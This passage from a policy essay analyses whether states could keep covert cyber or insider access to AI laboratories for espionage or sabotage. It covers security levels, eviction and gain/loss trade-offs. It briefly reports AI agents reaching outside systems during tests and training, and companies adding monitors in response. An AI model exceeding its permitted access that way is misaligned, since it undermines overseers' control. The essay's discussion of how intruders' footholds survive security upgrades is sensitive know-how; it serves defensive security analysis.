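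In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that, when Ding copied the files, he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months in prison minus one day. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

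The court's decision means that Ding is not a proven Chinese agent, but his case does show how much an ordinary engineer at a leading AI company could take over nearly a year. It is much weaker evidence about sabotage, even assuming he had been willing. He could copy files on any convenient day that year, and they remained useful after he resigned. To interfere with a training run, a state would have needed him at Google on the day it gave the order, with permission to change the relevant system. On some days he was in China while an intern used his card, and by early 2024 he had left the company.

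Suppose an engineer works at a company for five years and has access to its main training cluster for 18 months of that time. To steal from the cluster, she needs only one opportunity in those 18 months, but to sabotage it in a crisis, she must have access when the crisis comes. If the crisis is equally likely to come at any point in the five years, there is a 30 per cent chance that she will. If the intelligence service then has an 80 per cent chance of reaching her in time, and there is a 50 per cent chance that she agrees to act, the overall chance that it can use her for sabotage falls to 12 per cent. These odds are invented, but any realistic estimate would have the same three factors.

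Whether an insider will agree to sabotage may be the hardest thing to predict. Someone who has passed documents for years may still refuse to wreck her colleagues' work, especially since investigators would start with the few people who could have done it. If the intelligence service has kept her inactive to protect her, it has never tested whether she follows instructions. Herbig's data on how long spies last don't help here, because they cover active spying rather than time spent waiting.

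### Smaller projects, vetting and AI engineers

An AI company can reduce the value of insiders by dividing its work into compartments, so that each employee can see and change only what their job requires. Suppose a foreign service recruits three people at random from a staff of 1,000. If 400 employees can reach the main training system, the chance that at least one recruit can is 78 per cent. If only 50 can, the chance is 14 per cent. A real service would try to recruit from those 50, but it would first have to find out who they are. Compartments would also leave investigators with fewer suspects after a leak.

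Compartments slow researchers down and lead them to repeat each other's mistakes, because they cannot see each other's work. A company in a race will therefore be tempted to relax the compartments. A government project that grows out of several companies may also inherit people who already know more than their new compartments allow.

Vetting has limited effect against someone who turns after being hired. Ding had been at Google for about three years when he began to copy files, so even a perfect check in 2019 might have found nothing. Orr had passed the vetting for Top Secret clearances. Clearances also cover only part of the problem, since 44 per cent of Herbig's most recent group did not hold a current one and relied on accomplices, memory, theft or documents they had kept. Vetting probably works better against planted employees, such as the North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's investigations,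 because they have to invent a past.

AI systems now do a growing share of the engineering at AI companies, which could reduce the number of potential human insiders but increase the access each one has. If a team of 100 shrinks to ten people who supervise AI agents, a foreign service has fewer people to recruit. But each of the ten may be able to approve changes across a much larger part of the system, and may be the only human who looks at them. Automated reviewers can check every change, which no human team had time to do, though their value depends on who can alter or overrule them. The remaining supervisors are more clearly valuable for espionage, because they know more about the whole project than most of the 100 did. A service may therefore end up with fewer but more valuable insiders, and lose more when one resigns.

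### Suspicion of foreign-born staff

Suspecting every employee from a rival country, or every foreign-born employee, of spying after a case like Ding's is unjust to nearly all of them and works badly as security. According to FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, 65 per cent of the American spies in Herbig's 2008 study were native-born, so a company that watched only immigrants would have missed most of the people in the study. That figure does not measure the risk per person, and it leaves out foreign nationals such as Ding.

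Even a much higher risk among foreign-born staff would not justify excluding them as a group. If a company employed 1,000 of them and 20 were working for a foreign service, an implausibly high number, removing them all would punish 980 innocent people. Many of these might be researchers the company could not easily replace, and some would take their skills to a competitor or back to the country the company was worried about.

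Suspecting employees because of where they were born can also increase the risk of spying. Disgruntlement is one of the more common motives in Herbig's data, and employees who are passed over because of their birthplace have a reason to be disgruntled. A rival's intelligence service is also most likely to pressure employees who have family in its country. Those employees can warn the company, but they are unlikely to if they expect to lose their jobs for reporting it. Limits on what each job can access, applied to everyone, would have covered Walker and Hanssen as well as Ding.

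## Whether access survives security upgrades

An AI company that takes foreign spies seriously can do more than limit what each job can access. Three kinds of change matter for an intruder who is already inside. The company may close the route the intruder used to get in, find the intruder and remove whatever they left behind, or rebuild by moving its work to systems the intruder has never touched.

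Patching the flaw or changing the password that an intruder used to get in affects existing access the least, because an implant can keep working afterward. The company can truthfully report that it has fixed the original weakness while the intruder is still there.

A company can also take much longer to discover that someone is using a route than to close it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms got a key that let them use models at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, outside their assigned work. The route had been open for several weeks when an outside tip alerted the company in April 2026. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took a model or breached the core networks, but a spy with the same opening might have spent those weeks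 gaining other footholds that would have survived the closure.

Searching for intruders helps more, though a search that finds nothing still leaves doubt. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a foreign service is inside a company, and that a search would find it 70 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the service is there falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.60), or about 17 per cent. Searching again with the same tools would lower that chance only slightly, because the tools would probably miss the same things.

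Only rebuilding can give a company high confidence that an intruder is gone, because it works even if the company does not know where the intruder is hiding. Rebuilding works only if the company leaves behind everything that could carry the access. New servers that run copied software under the old administrators' accounts may preserve the intruder's access, as can a new data centre.

### What an eviction costs

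Cleaning up after the SolarWinds breach took more than six months, even though American agencies knew which product had let the Russians in. A victim that finds one foothold has to decide when to stop looking for others without ever getting confirmation that it has found them all.

For AI companies, lost computing time also complicates decisions about containing an intruder and recovering, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out. The paper warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary office networks may be infeasible at the volume of data that AI systems move. If a company paid $2 an hour for each of 100,000 chips, shutting the cluster down for three weeks to search and rebuild would waste about $100 million while its competitors went on training. Its managers would be tempted to close the intruder's known route in, run one search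 and carry on.

When access stops working, the foreign service may not know whether the company found the intrusion or merely replaced a machine. Working access doesn't prove that the intrusion is still secret either, because a company that has found an intruder may watch them for a while before acting.

### The five security levels

The most widely used scale for AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with 32 experts and a review of published attacks. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without training it. The report lists 38 ways to steal them, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker each should stop.

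| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, records of who has accessed what |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Frequent searches for intruders, two independent layers of security |
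| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Constant searches on every device with access, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much priority the attacker gives an operation as well as in the attacker's skill. RAND says the states in the SL4 category can run such operations more than 100 times a year, whereas SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states care about most. Sabotaging a project that might dominate the world would presumably be one of those few, so a company at SL4 could not count on stopping it.

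The experts agreed on much of SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others claimed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

RAND's benchmarks include regular searches for intruders only at SL3 and above. SL3 also includes comparing systems with a clean reference copy, and honeypots, which are decoys that expose anyone who touches them. A company could therefore meet the SL2 benchmark, with good passwords and prompt updates, without ever looking for an intruder who got in before those improvements. At SL3, a spy who checks whether he can still reach an important server may touch a decoy and be exposed.

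Extra layers of security also do less against an intruder who is already past some of them. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each of eight independent layers, someone starting outside has a 0.4 per cent chance of getting through them all, while an intruder already past six has a 25 per cent chance of getting through the rest. The company can remove that advantage by putting the new layers between the intruder and the model, but it has to do this without knowing where the intruder is.

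### Where AI companies stand

In May 2025 a leader of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit working on the highest security level, noted in the talk *Security* that AI companies' current levels were not public. Some of the companies' security aims are public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and the blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the recommendations name RAND's SL4.

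The company's own plans are more cautious. In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It describes its models as highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal them, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It also says AI systems could plausibly automate all the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, but some of the security improvements may come after the time when rivals have most reason to attack.

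Anthropic has become more optimistic about isolated networks. In May 2026 it was sceptical that they were feasible within one to two years, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). By October it had run work in prototype environments to measure the loss of productivity, and had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype gave little attention to physical security, so these steps are progress towards a more secure company but don't show that Anthropic has become one.

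Outside assessments are harsher. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports on a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts. Participants thought many AI laboratories still had security closer to that of a university or start-up, leaving them open to undetected intrusions. They particularly objected to companies learning of breaches afterwards or from third parties, which is how Anthropic learned about its contractors nine months later.

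That judgement covers laboratories in general and is more than a year old. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a more recent and specific assessment on the security blog rud.is, calls the company's monitoring design thoughtful but points out that monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Anthropic publishes more than it has to, so its disclosures do not show that quieter companies are safer.

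### Progress towards the fifth level

The SL5 Task Force published the first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) in March 2026, with contributions from security staff at several leading AI companies. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years of time, up to $1 billion and access that the attacker's state has built up over decades. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

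Under the draft, all development and training would take place on a network with no outside connections. The most capable models would be kept in smaller enclaves within that network, each in a single building and running only approved code. Two people would have to authorise critical operations. Data links between sites would need two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that compromising one supplier would not be enough to compromise a link.

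Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot retrofit such capabilities at short notice, because these depend on how buildings and chips are designed. A company that reaches SL5 will therefore probably have moved to new buildings and new machines, leaving most of an intruder's old implants behind. But people and data would still move across. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, and it says that the best available methods for screening incoming data are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

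The timing of the upgrade could hurt an attacker even more than the technology. The task force wants companies to prepare in advance so that they can switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company would have the most reason to switch when its work became important enough to sabotage. A foreign service that had tested its access every year until then would have tested it against the weaker security, and might lose it just as its government began to consider an attack. Six months is also close to the 5.74 months that a cheated country has in Gan's model, so a rival could start cheating and start the switch to SL5 on the same day.

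Other work on standards is at an early stage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, published Guo and Tomlinson's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The agenda for NIST's workshop that month lists sessions on the SL5 draft and on a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). Experts are still writing a standard for SL3, which suggests that most companies will not reach SL5 soon.

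Secure sites for running finished models may come sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes sites designed to withstand attacks by advanced states, which governments or companies could build today with proven technology. They would use strict partitioning and one-way data links. But the security of these sites matters little to a state that wants to stop a rival from training a new model.

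### Levels written for theft

The security levels in RAND's 2024 study cover only the theft or copying of model weights. The study sets aside integrity (whether anyone has altered the model) and availability (whether its owner can use it), which are what a saboteur attacks.

Much of the security that protects against theft also protects against sabotage over a network, because thieves and saboteurs both have to get in. Better logins, searches for intruders, vetting and isolated networks make entry harder for both, and the two cases differ only once the intruder is inside.

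Several of RAND's measures rely on a thief having to get a very large file out. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the company limits the outgoing connection to one megabyte a second. Copying the model would take 23 days, even if the thief could use the whole connection and nobody noticed. A saboteur doesn't have to take anything out, so the limit doesn't slow him down. Measures like this could make a company much safer from theft but leave it almost as exposed to sabotage.

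Preventing theft can also conflict with preventing sabotage. Among its SL5 measures, RAND recommends that companies put security well ahead of availability, for example by refusing to connect outside equipment to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault. That keeps thieves out, but it could slow recovery from sabotage. Weights are also easier to isolate than everything a training run depends on, because a company can keep its models in a few closely guarded places but needs power, cooling and hundreds of people to keep a cluster running.

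RAND's later work suggests that a different asset requires a different scale. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts RAND's framework to research ideas, which people can pass on in a short conversation, and sets out 44 methods of attack and a separate set of five levels. A company at SL4 for theft is not necessarily at the equivalent of SL4 for sabotage.

The SL5 draft covers integrity and availability, and it says that rival states have strong incentives to stop a company from automating its research. But its rules for buildings depend on whether the company is worried only about theft or also about sabotage. A company that follows the theft-only rules might call itself SL5 while being less protected against sabotage than the name suggests.

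Anthropic has built a prototype defence, aimed partly at sabotage, that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This would make it harder for an intruder to swap or alter a model after training. As part of this work, Anthropic began signing all internal traffic to and from its models, and the checks have already caught one harmless glitch. The defence protects the integrity of a finished model but does not prevent disruption to a training run.

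### The changes after summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, leading companies' AI agents reached outside systems during tests and training. The companies responded by tightening controls on their own models, and some of those controls would also affect a foreign spy.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes several changes:

- It paused its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks. Most have resumed with a new automated monitor, while others wait for manual review or a better version of the monitor.
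- It restarted internal cyber tests with new safeguards.
- It extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.
- It began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

In its October roadmap, Anthropic says it wants to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027, with AI systems checking them for signs of trouble from human insiders, AI agents or outside attackers.

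Such records would make maintaining access riskier for an intruder. A dormant implant may leave few traces, but every visit to check it adds an entry that software can compare with millions of others. An insider could face a similar risk, since even an engineer with permission to open a system may attract attention if her job doesn't require it.

The pauses also weaken the argument that AI companies will never stop work to deal with a security problem. Anthropic held up some of its training for weeks. But it did so after public embarrassment over its own models, and a company that only suspects a spy might not accept the same delay.

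### AI on both sides

AI systems that search code for flaws could shorten how long existing access lasts. If defenders found flaws ten times as fast as in RAND's zero-day data, a flaw's average life would fall from 6.9 years to about eight months, and its chance of staying secret for a year would fall from 87 to 23 per cent.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, once estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling about every eight months, and its May 2026 results were above the earlier trend. According to rud.is, Anthropic concluded from pre-release tests that its Mythos 5 model was a large advance in offensive capability. The company withheld the model from general release and started Project Glasswing to work with others on securing critical software.

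Defenders may have the advantage because they can use such models first and on their own code. A software maker has the complete source and can repair what it finds, while an attacker often has to work from outside. One participant in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting expected AI to let defenders fix flaws at a speed attackers could not match. IAPS's *After Mythos* says that limiting access to a model gives defenders an advantage only if agencies and defenders share what they learn. Fixes also don't protect the target until it installs them.

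Attackers can use similar models, and they need only one flaw that defenders have missed. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes the skill as useful to both sides. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) claims that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individual hackers. That matters less for states, which already had the labour. In September 2025, however, Anthropic detected a campaign, probably by a Chinese state group, in which it estimated that AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work against about 30 targets. A state that can automate that much may be able to replace lost access much faster.

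Whether a state has access in a crisis depends on how quickly it loses access and how quickly it regains it. If access lasts *m* years on average and takes *r* years on average to regain, the state has access *m*/(*m* + *r*) of the time. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | Access lasts | Time to regain it | Share of time with access | Chance of regaining lost access within six months |
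|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4 years | 1 year | 80% | 39% |
| AI finds old flaws faster | 1 year | 1 year | 50% | 39% |
| AI also speeds up new break-ins | 1 year | 3 months | 80% | 86% |
| AI makes new break-ins harder instead | 1 year | 4 years | 20% | 12% |

In the third row, the state has access as often as it did before AI and recovers faster from a loss. But it has to break in four times as often, and each attempt may alert the target. A successful break-in also restores only present access, so AI would also have to speed up the work of turning that into ready access.

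Getting better at finding software flaws does little to stop intruders who use stolen accounts, as Volt Typhoon did, or recruited employees. The experts at the 2025 meeting expected AI to help defenders against flaws in code but to make impersonation and other ways of tricking people more effective. If they are right, stockpiling secret flaws for years will become a poor strategy, and states will rely even more on stolen accounts and insiders.

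Evidence is missing on whether AI finds software flaws faster than new code adds them. If the flaws it finds are mostly old and programmers add few new ones, the number of remaining flaws will shrink and defenders will gain. But if AI-written code adds flaws as fast as AI finds them, attackers will keep their supply. It would also help to know how long AI companies take to install fixes, and how soon evicted state groups return to the same victim.

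A company could directly measure how often footholds survive an upgrade by having trusted testers leave harmless ones in its systems beforehand, without telling the defenders where, and counting how many still worked afterwards. The count would include footholds that nobody found, which dwell-time statistics leave out. If none of 20 independent footholds survived, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the survival rate for footholds of that kind was below 14 per cent. A foreign service may hide its footholds better than the testers do, so its survival rate could be higher.

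## Using access for intelligence or for sabotage

A state whose foothold survives the target's upgrades can often use it for both spying and sabotage, because both require getting in and staying unnoticed. According to *JP 3-12*, the US military's manual on cyber operations, forces can use one access for several purposes, though access good enough for collecting information may not be enough to produce an effect, such as disrupting a system.

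The two purposes conflict because intelligence is collected over time and depends on secrecy, while sabotage prompts an investigation. According to the manual, spying in a network usually works only while it stays hidden, but the people who run or use the system will eventually notice an attack because it takes away something they need. Sabotage that subtly alters data can delay detection, since the network may appear normal until later effects reveal the attack.

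In the hypothetical case above, the service with the stolen finance account could disrupt the company for a week, but it would probably lose access to the mail it had been reading for two years.

### Who weighs the loss

An intelligence gain/loss assessment compares what an operation would achieve with the intelligence it would lose. American doctrine requires one, as far as practicable, before any action in foreign networks that could expose intelligence sources or methods. Commanders use it to weigh the operation's risks against reaching the same objective by other means. If a government could slow a rival's project just as much by cutting off its supply of chips, it would have little reason to give up a good source to do so.

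These rules come from the 2018 edition, the last one the public can read. The military revised the manual in December 2022 and restricted it to people with Defense Department access cards. A DefenseScoop reporter saw a copy, and *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines 'expeditionary cyberspace operations'* (2023) reports that the revision still calls for coordination with the intelligence agencies over gain/loss.

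The commander who wants the operation can't make the assessment alone, because he may not know what footholds other agencies or allies have in the same network. US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyberattacks, is responsible for clearing them with the rest of the government. Ryan Duff, who used to plan operations at Cyber Command, said in Vice's *How US Military Cybercom Hackers Hacked Islamic State Documents* that the entire government had examined every plan he saw, sometimes with foreign partners.

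### What a stream of intelligence is worth

Suppose a foothold yields intelligence worth 1 unit a year and has an 85 per cent chance of surviving each year. The government values next year's intelligence at 90 per cent of this year's, the rate that Axelrod and Iliev, in *Timing of cyber conflict*, use in their model of when to use such access. Next year's intelligence is then worth 0.9 × 0.85, or 0.765 units today. The year after that is worth 0.765 × 0.765, or about 0.59, and so on. The whole stream adds up to:

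1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.85) ≈ 4.3 units

Sabotage that is certain to end the access is worthwhile only if the minister values the delay to the rival's project more than about four years of guaranteed reports.

If the access has only a 50 per cent chance of surviving each year, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 units. The state gives up less by burning access (using it in a way that leads the target to find and close it) when it would probably have lost the access soon anyway.

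If the sabotage may fail, its success must be worth more to justify losing the access. The last column of the table assumes that the sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of working and ends the access either way.

| Chance that access survives each year | Gain needed if sabotage is sure to work | Gain needed if it works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 85% | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 5.4 |
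| 50% | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 13% | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The bottom row uses the one-year survival rate implied by Mandiant's median for espionage, and the 85 per cent row is close to the rate implied by RAND's zero-day data. Choosing one figure rather than the other would change the estimated loss from sabotage by a factor of almost four.

The bar also depends on how long the government expects the race to last. If it thinks the race will end in a couple of years, it may value next year's intelligence only half as much as this year's, which lowers the bar at 85 per cent survival from 4.3 to 1.7. But reports from inside a rival's laboratory would probably be worth more in those years than in quiet ones. If they were worth 3 units a year instead of 1, the bar would rise to 5.2, so an approaching crisis doesn't necessarily lower it.

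The calculation also treats the foothold as the state's only source. If an insider already supplies 60 per cent of the same information, the state loses only the other 40 per cent, or 1.7 units, when it loses the foothold.

### The forum that the military shut down

In 2008 the US military destroyed one of its own side's intelligence sources, a website that the CIA and the Saudi government had set up to uncover terrorist plots in Saudi Arabia. By early that year, senior American officers had become convinced that extremists were using the site to plan attacks on American forces in Iraq, according to a Washington Post report carried by Nextgov, *Dismantling of Saudi-CIA Web site illustrates need for clearer cyberwar policies* (2010).

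NBC News' *For cyberwarriors, murky terrain* gives more of the Post's account, which comes from anonymous former officials. Military specialists dismantled the forum over the CIA's objections. Some Saudi officials had known about the plan, but several important princes were "absolutely furious" at losing the source. The Post did not name the forum, and *Spy Forums*, a post on the specialist blog Jihadica, lists several candidates because many jihadist forums went down in 2008.

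If the account is right, the decision differed from the worked example, in which a single owner compares its own gain with its own loss. Here the military would have gained any improvement in its soldiers' safety, while the CIA and the Saudis lost the intelligence. An officer who expects attacks on his soldiers next month has little reason to value reports that would help the Saudi police next year, although a gain/loss assessment is supposed to make him take them into account.

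The government seems to have considered the loss before accepting it. According to the Lexington Institute's *Warfare In Cyberspace Grows Increasingly Complicated*, the Departments of Defense, State and Justice, the CIA and the NSA were all involved in authorising the operation. The outcome did not surprise Joseph Wippl, a CIA operations officer for 30 years. He says in Boston University's *U.S. cyberattacks CIA Web site* that the military will always ignore the consequences for a secret operation if American lives could be at risk.

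To judge whether the trade was a good one, we would need to know how many attacks it prevented and how many of the forum's users moved elsewhere. The case is also an imperfect guide to AI laboratories, because the CIA and the Saudis had created this source and could in principle have created another, whereas a foothold inside a well-guarded laboratory may take years to replace.

### Operation Glowing Symphony

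A 2016 dispute came closer to the choice an AI saboteur would face, because it concerned access to accounts the enemy controlled. In Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command set out to disrupt Islamic State (ISIS) propaganda online. The Hill's *Anti-ISIS cyber op struggled with issue of notifying allies* reports that Cyber Command obtained the login details of administrator accounts at online hosting sites, deleted files such as battlefield videos, and changed the passwords to lock the propagandists out.

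Anyone who was quietly reading those accounts would probably have lost their source when the passwords changed. *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate* (Volz, 2020) reports that at least one agency filed a formal objection to the plan. A former official told Volz that the argument was about the operation's scope rather than whether to go ahead, and that in some cases it was "a classic debate of collect vs destroy". The Defense Post, a military news site, attributes the objections to the FBI and the CIA, citing the Washington Post. The documents Cyber Command later released do not give the substance of the objections, so it is unclear how much the fear of losing intelligence contributed to them.

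Officials also disagreed about whether to tell allied governments, such as Germany's, before deleting material on servers in their countries. The hosting sites were spread over 35 countries. According to SC Magazine's *Pentagon removed online ISIS propaganda in secret Operation Glowing Symphony*, allies might cooperate less in future cyber investigations if they weren't told, but might leak the plan to the targets if they were told in advance. The risk of losing cooperation belongs in a gain/loss assessment too, because an offended ally may stop sharing information.

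The operation took time to prepare and clear. According to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM 120-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING*, every mission needed a gain/loss assessment, a political and military assessment, a legal review and a plan of the operation. The command also had to clear targets under an agreement between the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The news site CyberScoop quotes a briefing that called the vetting of targets "lengthy and difficult". Volz reports that the time spent resolving objections kept the command from running the operation as first designed, though he could not establish the length of the delay.

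In 2018 President Trump replaced the rules with classified ones that require less consultation between agencies. The change should help a government that has only months to stop a rival's AI project, but it also gives the people who would lose a source fewer chances to object. For targets that may appear only briefly, the Department of Defense recommends doing as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible in advance. Officials could avoid some of this conflict in the same way, by deciding before a crisis which footholds in a rival's laboratories they would be willing to give up, and for what.

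Cyber Command judged after 120 days that the operation had succeeded, because it had cost ISIS time and resources and disrupted its media work. The National Security Archive, the non-governmental group that obtained many of the documents, more cautiously judged the operation at least a partial success in *Joint Task Force ARES Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (2018). A news report, *U.S. Cyberweapons, Used Against Iran and North Korea, Are a Disappointment*, says that officials later found the deleted material restored or moved to other servers. These accounts are compatible, since a group that has to rebuild its archive loses time even if it succeeds.

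The operation also produced some intelligence. American agencies had prepared to watch how ISIS members reacted, and the task force captured data that it then had to find people to analyse. The simple example leaves out this benefit. A target repairing damage may contact suppliers, open backup sites and discuss the problem on monitored channels, but the state needs another source to see any of this.

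In both 2008 and 2016, the side that wanted to act eventually got its way. These cases don't show that it usually does, because when the intelligence agencies win such an argument, nothing happens to the target and reporters have no incident to investigate.

### Losing sight of a rival that cheats

An AI agreement would make the choice harder, because the enforcer may need the same access both to detect a violation and to stop it. Suppose two countries have agreed not to train larger models, and one of them has a foothold in the other's leading laboratory and learns that a secret training run has begun. If it only watches, it keeps its source, but the run continues, and in Gan's model a cheated country may have less than six months to respond.

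Accusing the rival openly could end the enforcer's access without stopping the run. The rival would study the accusation for details that only someone inside could know, much as the Crypto machines Libya used came under suspicion after President Reagan described Libyan messages. The enforcer could make the accusation vague to protect its source, but other governments would then have less reason to believe it.

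Sabotage might stop the run temporarily. The enforcer would then need to know whether the rival had given up, was repairing the damage or had moved the work to another site, but it would have just lost its best way to find out. The Department of Defense warns that the wider effects of cyberattacks are often subtle, and that assessing them frequently takes a lot of intelligence work.

How much the lost access matters depends on what else the enforcer can see. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival has secretly resumed, and that a working foothold would reveal this 90 per cent of the time. If the foothold shows nothing, the chance falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9 per cent. If the foothold is gone and the remaining sources would reveal a new run only 40 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 38 per cent. The enforcer must then either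 attack again, without the foothold it used the first time and perhaps against a project that has stopped, or do nothing about one that may be running.

The Americans could more easily tell whether their disruption of ISIS had lasted, because propaganda works only if people see it, and anyone who looked for the videos could discover that they were back. An AI training run can be carried out in secret, and its owner can keep the finished model private for months.

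The worked example therefore understates what an enforcer loses through sabotage, because it values every year's intelligence equally. If the reports from the first year after an attack were worth 3 units, and each later year's reports were still worth 1, the threshold for sabotage would rise from 4.3 to 6.3.

An agreement could reduce this loss by giving inspectors the right to visit sites after an alleged violation. The enforcer would then depend less on the foothold, and might not need sabotage if the inspectors could establish what had happened. But inspectors can visit only the sites they know about, and a rival that had hidden one training run might hide the next somewhere else.

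### Keeping a foothold for each purpose

A state could try to avoid the conflict by keeping one foothold for reading and another for sabotage. If it attacked, it would give up the second and hope to keep the first. This works only if the investigation doesn't find the first. The Department of Defense warns that the effect of one capability may draw an adversary's attention to a system and so endanger another capability that had gone unnoticed. Two footholds in the same cluster therefore offer little protection. A foothold in the cluster and an insider in the finance department would offer more, though the insider would see less of the training run.

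Even an unused sabotage foothold puts the intelligence foothold at risk. Suppose each has a 15 per cent chance of discovery a year, and that when the company finds the sabotage foothold, its search also uncovers the intelligence foothold half the time. The intelligence foothold's chance of surviving a year then falls from 85 per cent to 0.85 × (1 − 0.15 × 0.5), or about 79 per cent. If the state replaces each sabotage foothold it loses, the value of the intelligence stream falls by about a fifth, from 4.3 units to 3.4, even if the state never attacks.

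In return, the state has a 50 per cent chance of still being able to read the rival's communications after an attack. This trade-off may suit a state that expects to enforce an agreement by sabotage, but it does not suit one that mainly wants information and would attack only in an extreme case.

Access kept for sabotage also needs upkeep. According to the Department of Defense, software kept for contingencies and seldom accessed may need periodic refreshing and retesting to confirm that it is still secure and can still produce the intended effect. A state that is spying can tell that its access still works whenever a new document arrives, but an unused sabotage foothold produces no such sign, so the state has to run tests that may expose it.

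If different agencies run the two footholds, each also has to know enough about the other's work to avoid exposing it. More people then know about both footholds, and any of them could betray or reveal both.

### What the target can infer

If the same access can serve both espionage and sabotage, a laboratory that finds a foothold has to guess what it was for. The US military uses the neutral term "malicious cyberspace activity" for what adversaries do in networks, because their objectives and intent may be uncertain.

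This uncertainty can create a security dilemma, in which a step one state takes for its own safety makes another feel less safe. A state may gain covert access to a rival's laboratory only to check that the rival is keeping an agreement. If the rival discovers this access and takes it for preparation for sabotage, it may tighten its security, hide its work or prepare an attack of its own. The first state then knows less about the rival's work than before and has more reason to worry.

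The target does have some evidence of an intruder's purpose, though. The American agencies judged Volt Typhoon's purpose from its choice of victims and its behaviour. The choice of victim reveals less when it is an AI laboratory, because a rival could want either to steal its secrets or to stop its work. The foothold's location inside the laboratory may reveal more. Suppose the defenders initially put the chance that an intruder is preparing sabotage at 30 per cent. If they find the foothold in the controls for the building's power supply, and saboteurs are ten times as likely as spies to leave one there, the chance rises to 81 per cent. If they find it in the researchers' mail, where saboteurs and spies are equally likely to leave one, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

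An intruder's behaviour also helps defenders tell spying from preparation for sabotage. An intruder who copies research papers every week is probably a spy, at least for now. One who has sat for two years in a system that holds no documents worth reading is harder to explain as a spy, though he may be waiting to move somewhere more useful. But defenders can't tell from a spy's behaviour whether his government will later decide to use his access for sabotage.

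A state that wants a rival to see its spying as mere monitoring therefore has a reason to stay out of systems that only a saboteur would need. If it stays out, it may lack ready access for sabotage when it discovers a violation.

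## What one use reveals, and when use is worth it

An attack gives the target much more to investigate than an unused foothold does. Investigators may learn four things from it, and each takes different options away from the attacker.

| What investigators learn | Example | What the attacker can no longer count on |
|---|---|---|
| The foothold | A hidden program on one server | This way into this target |
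| The flaw | The programming error that let the program in | Any other operation that needs the same flaw, once owners install a fix |
| The method | Damaging a factory's machines through the computers that control them | Surprise against anyone with similar machines |
| The actor | The government that gave the order | Deniability, and perhaps safety from retaliation |

Investigators can learn any of these without the others. In many of the BRICKSTORM cases, they found the implant but not how it got in. Sometimes most of the harm comes from the actor being identified. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, cite the alleged American hacking of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, which damaged relations between the United States and Germany. Other attackers may want to be recognised. Axelrod and Iliev presume that Iran rushed an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to show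 audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. The attack spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company finished cleaning up within four days.

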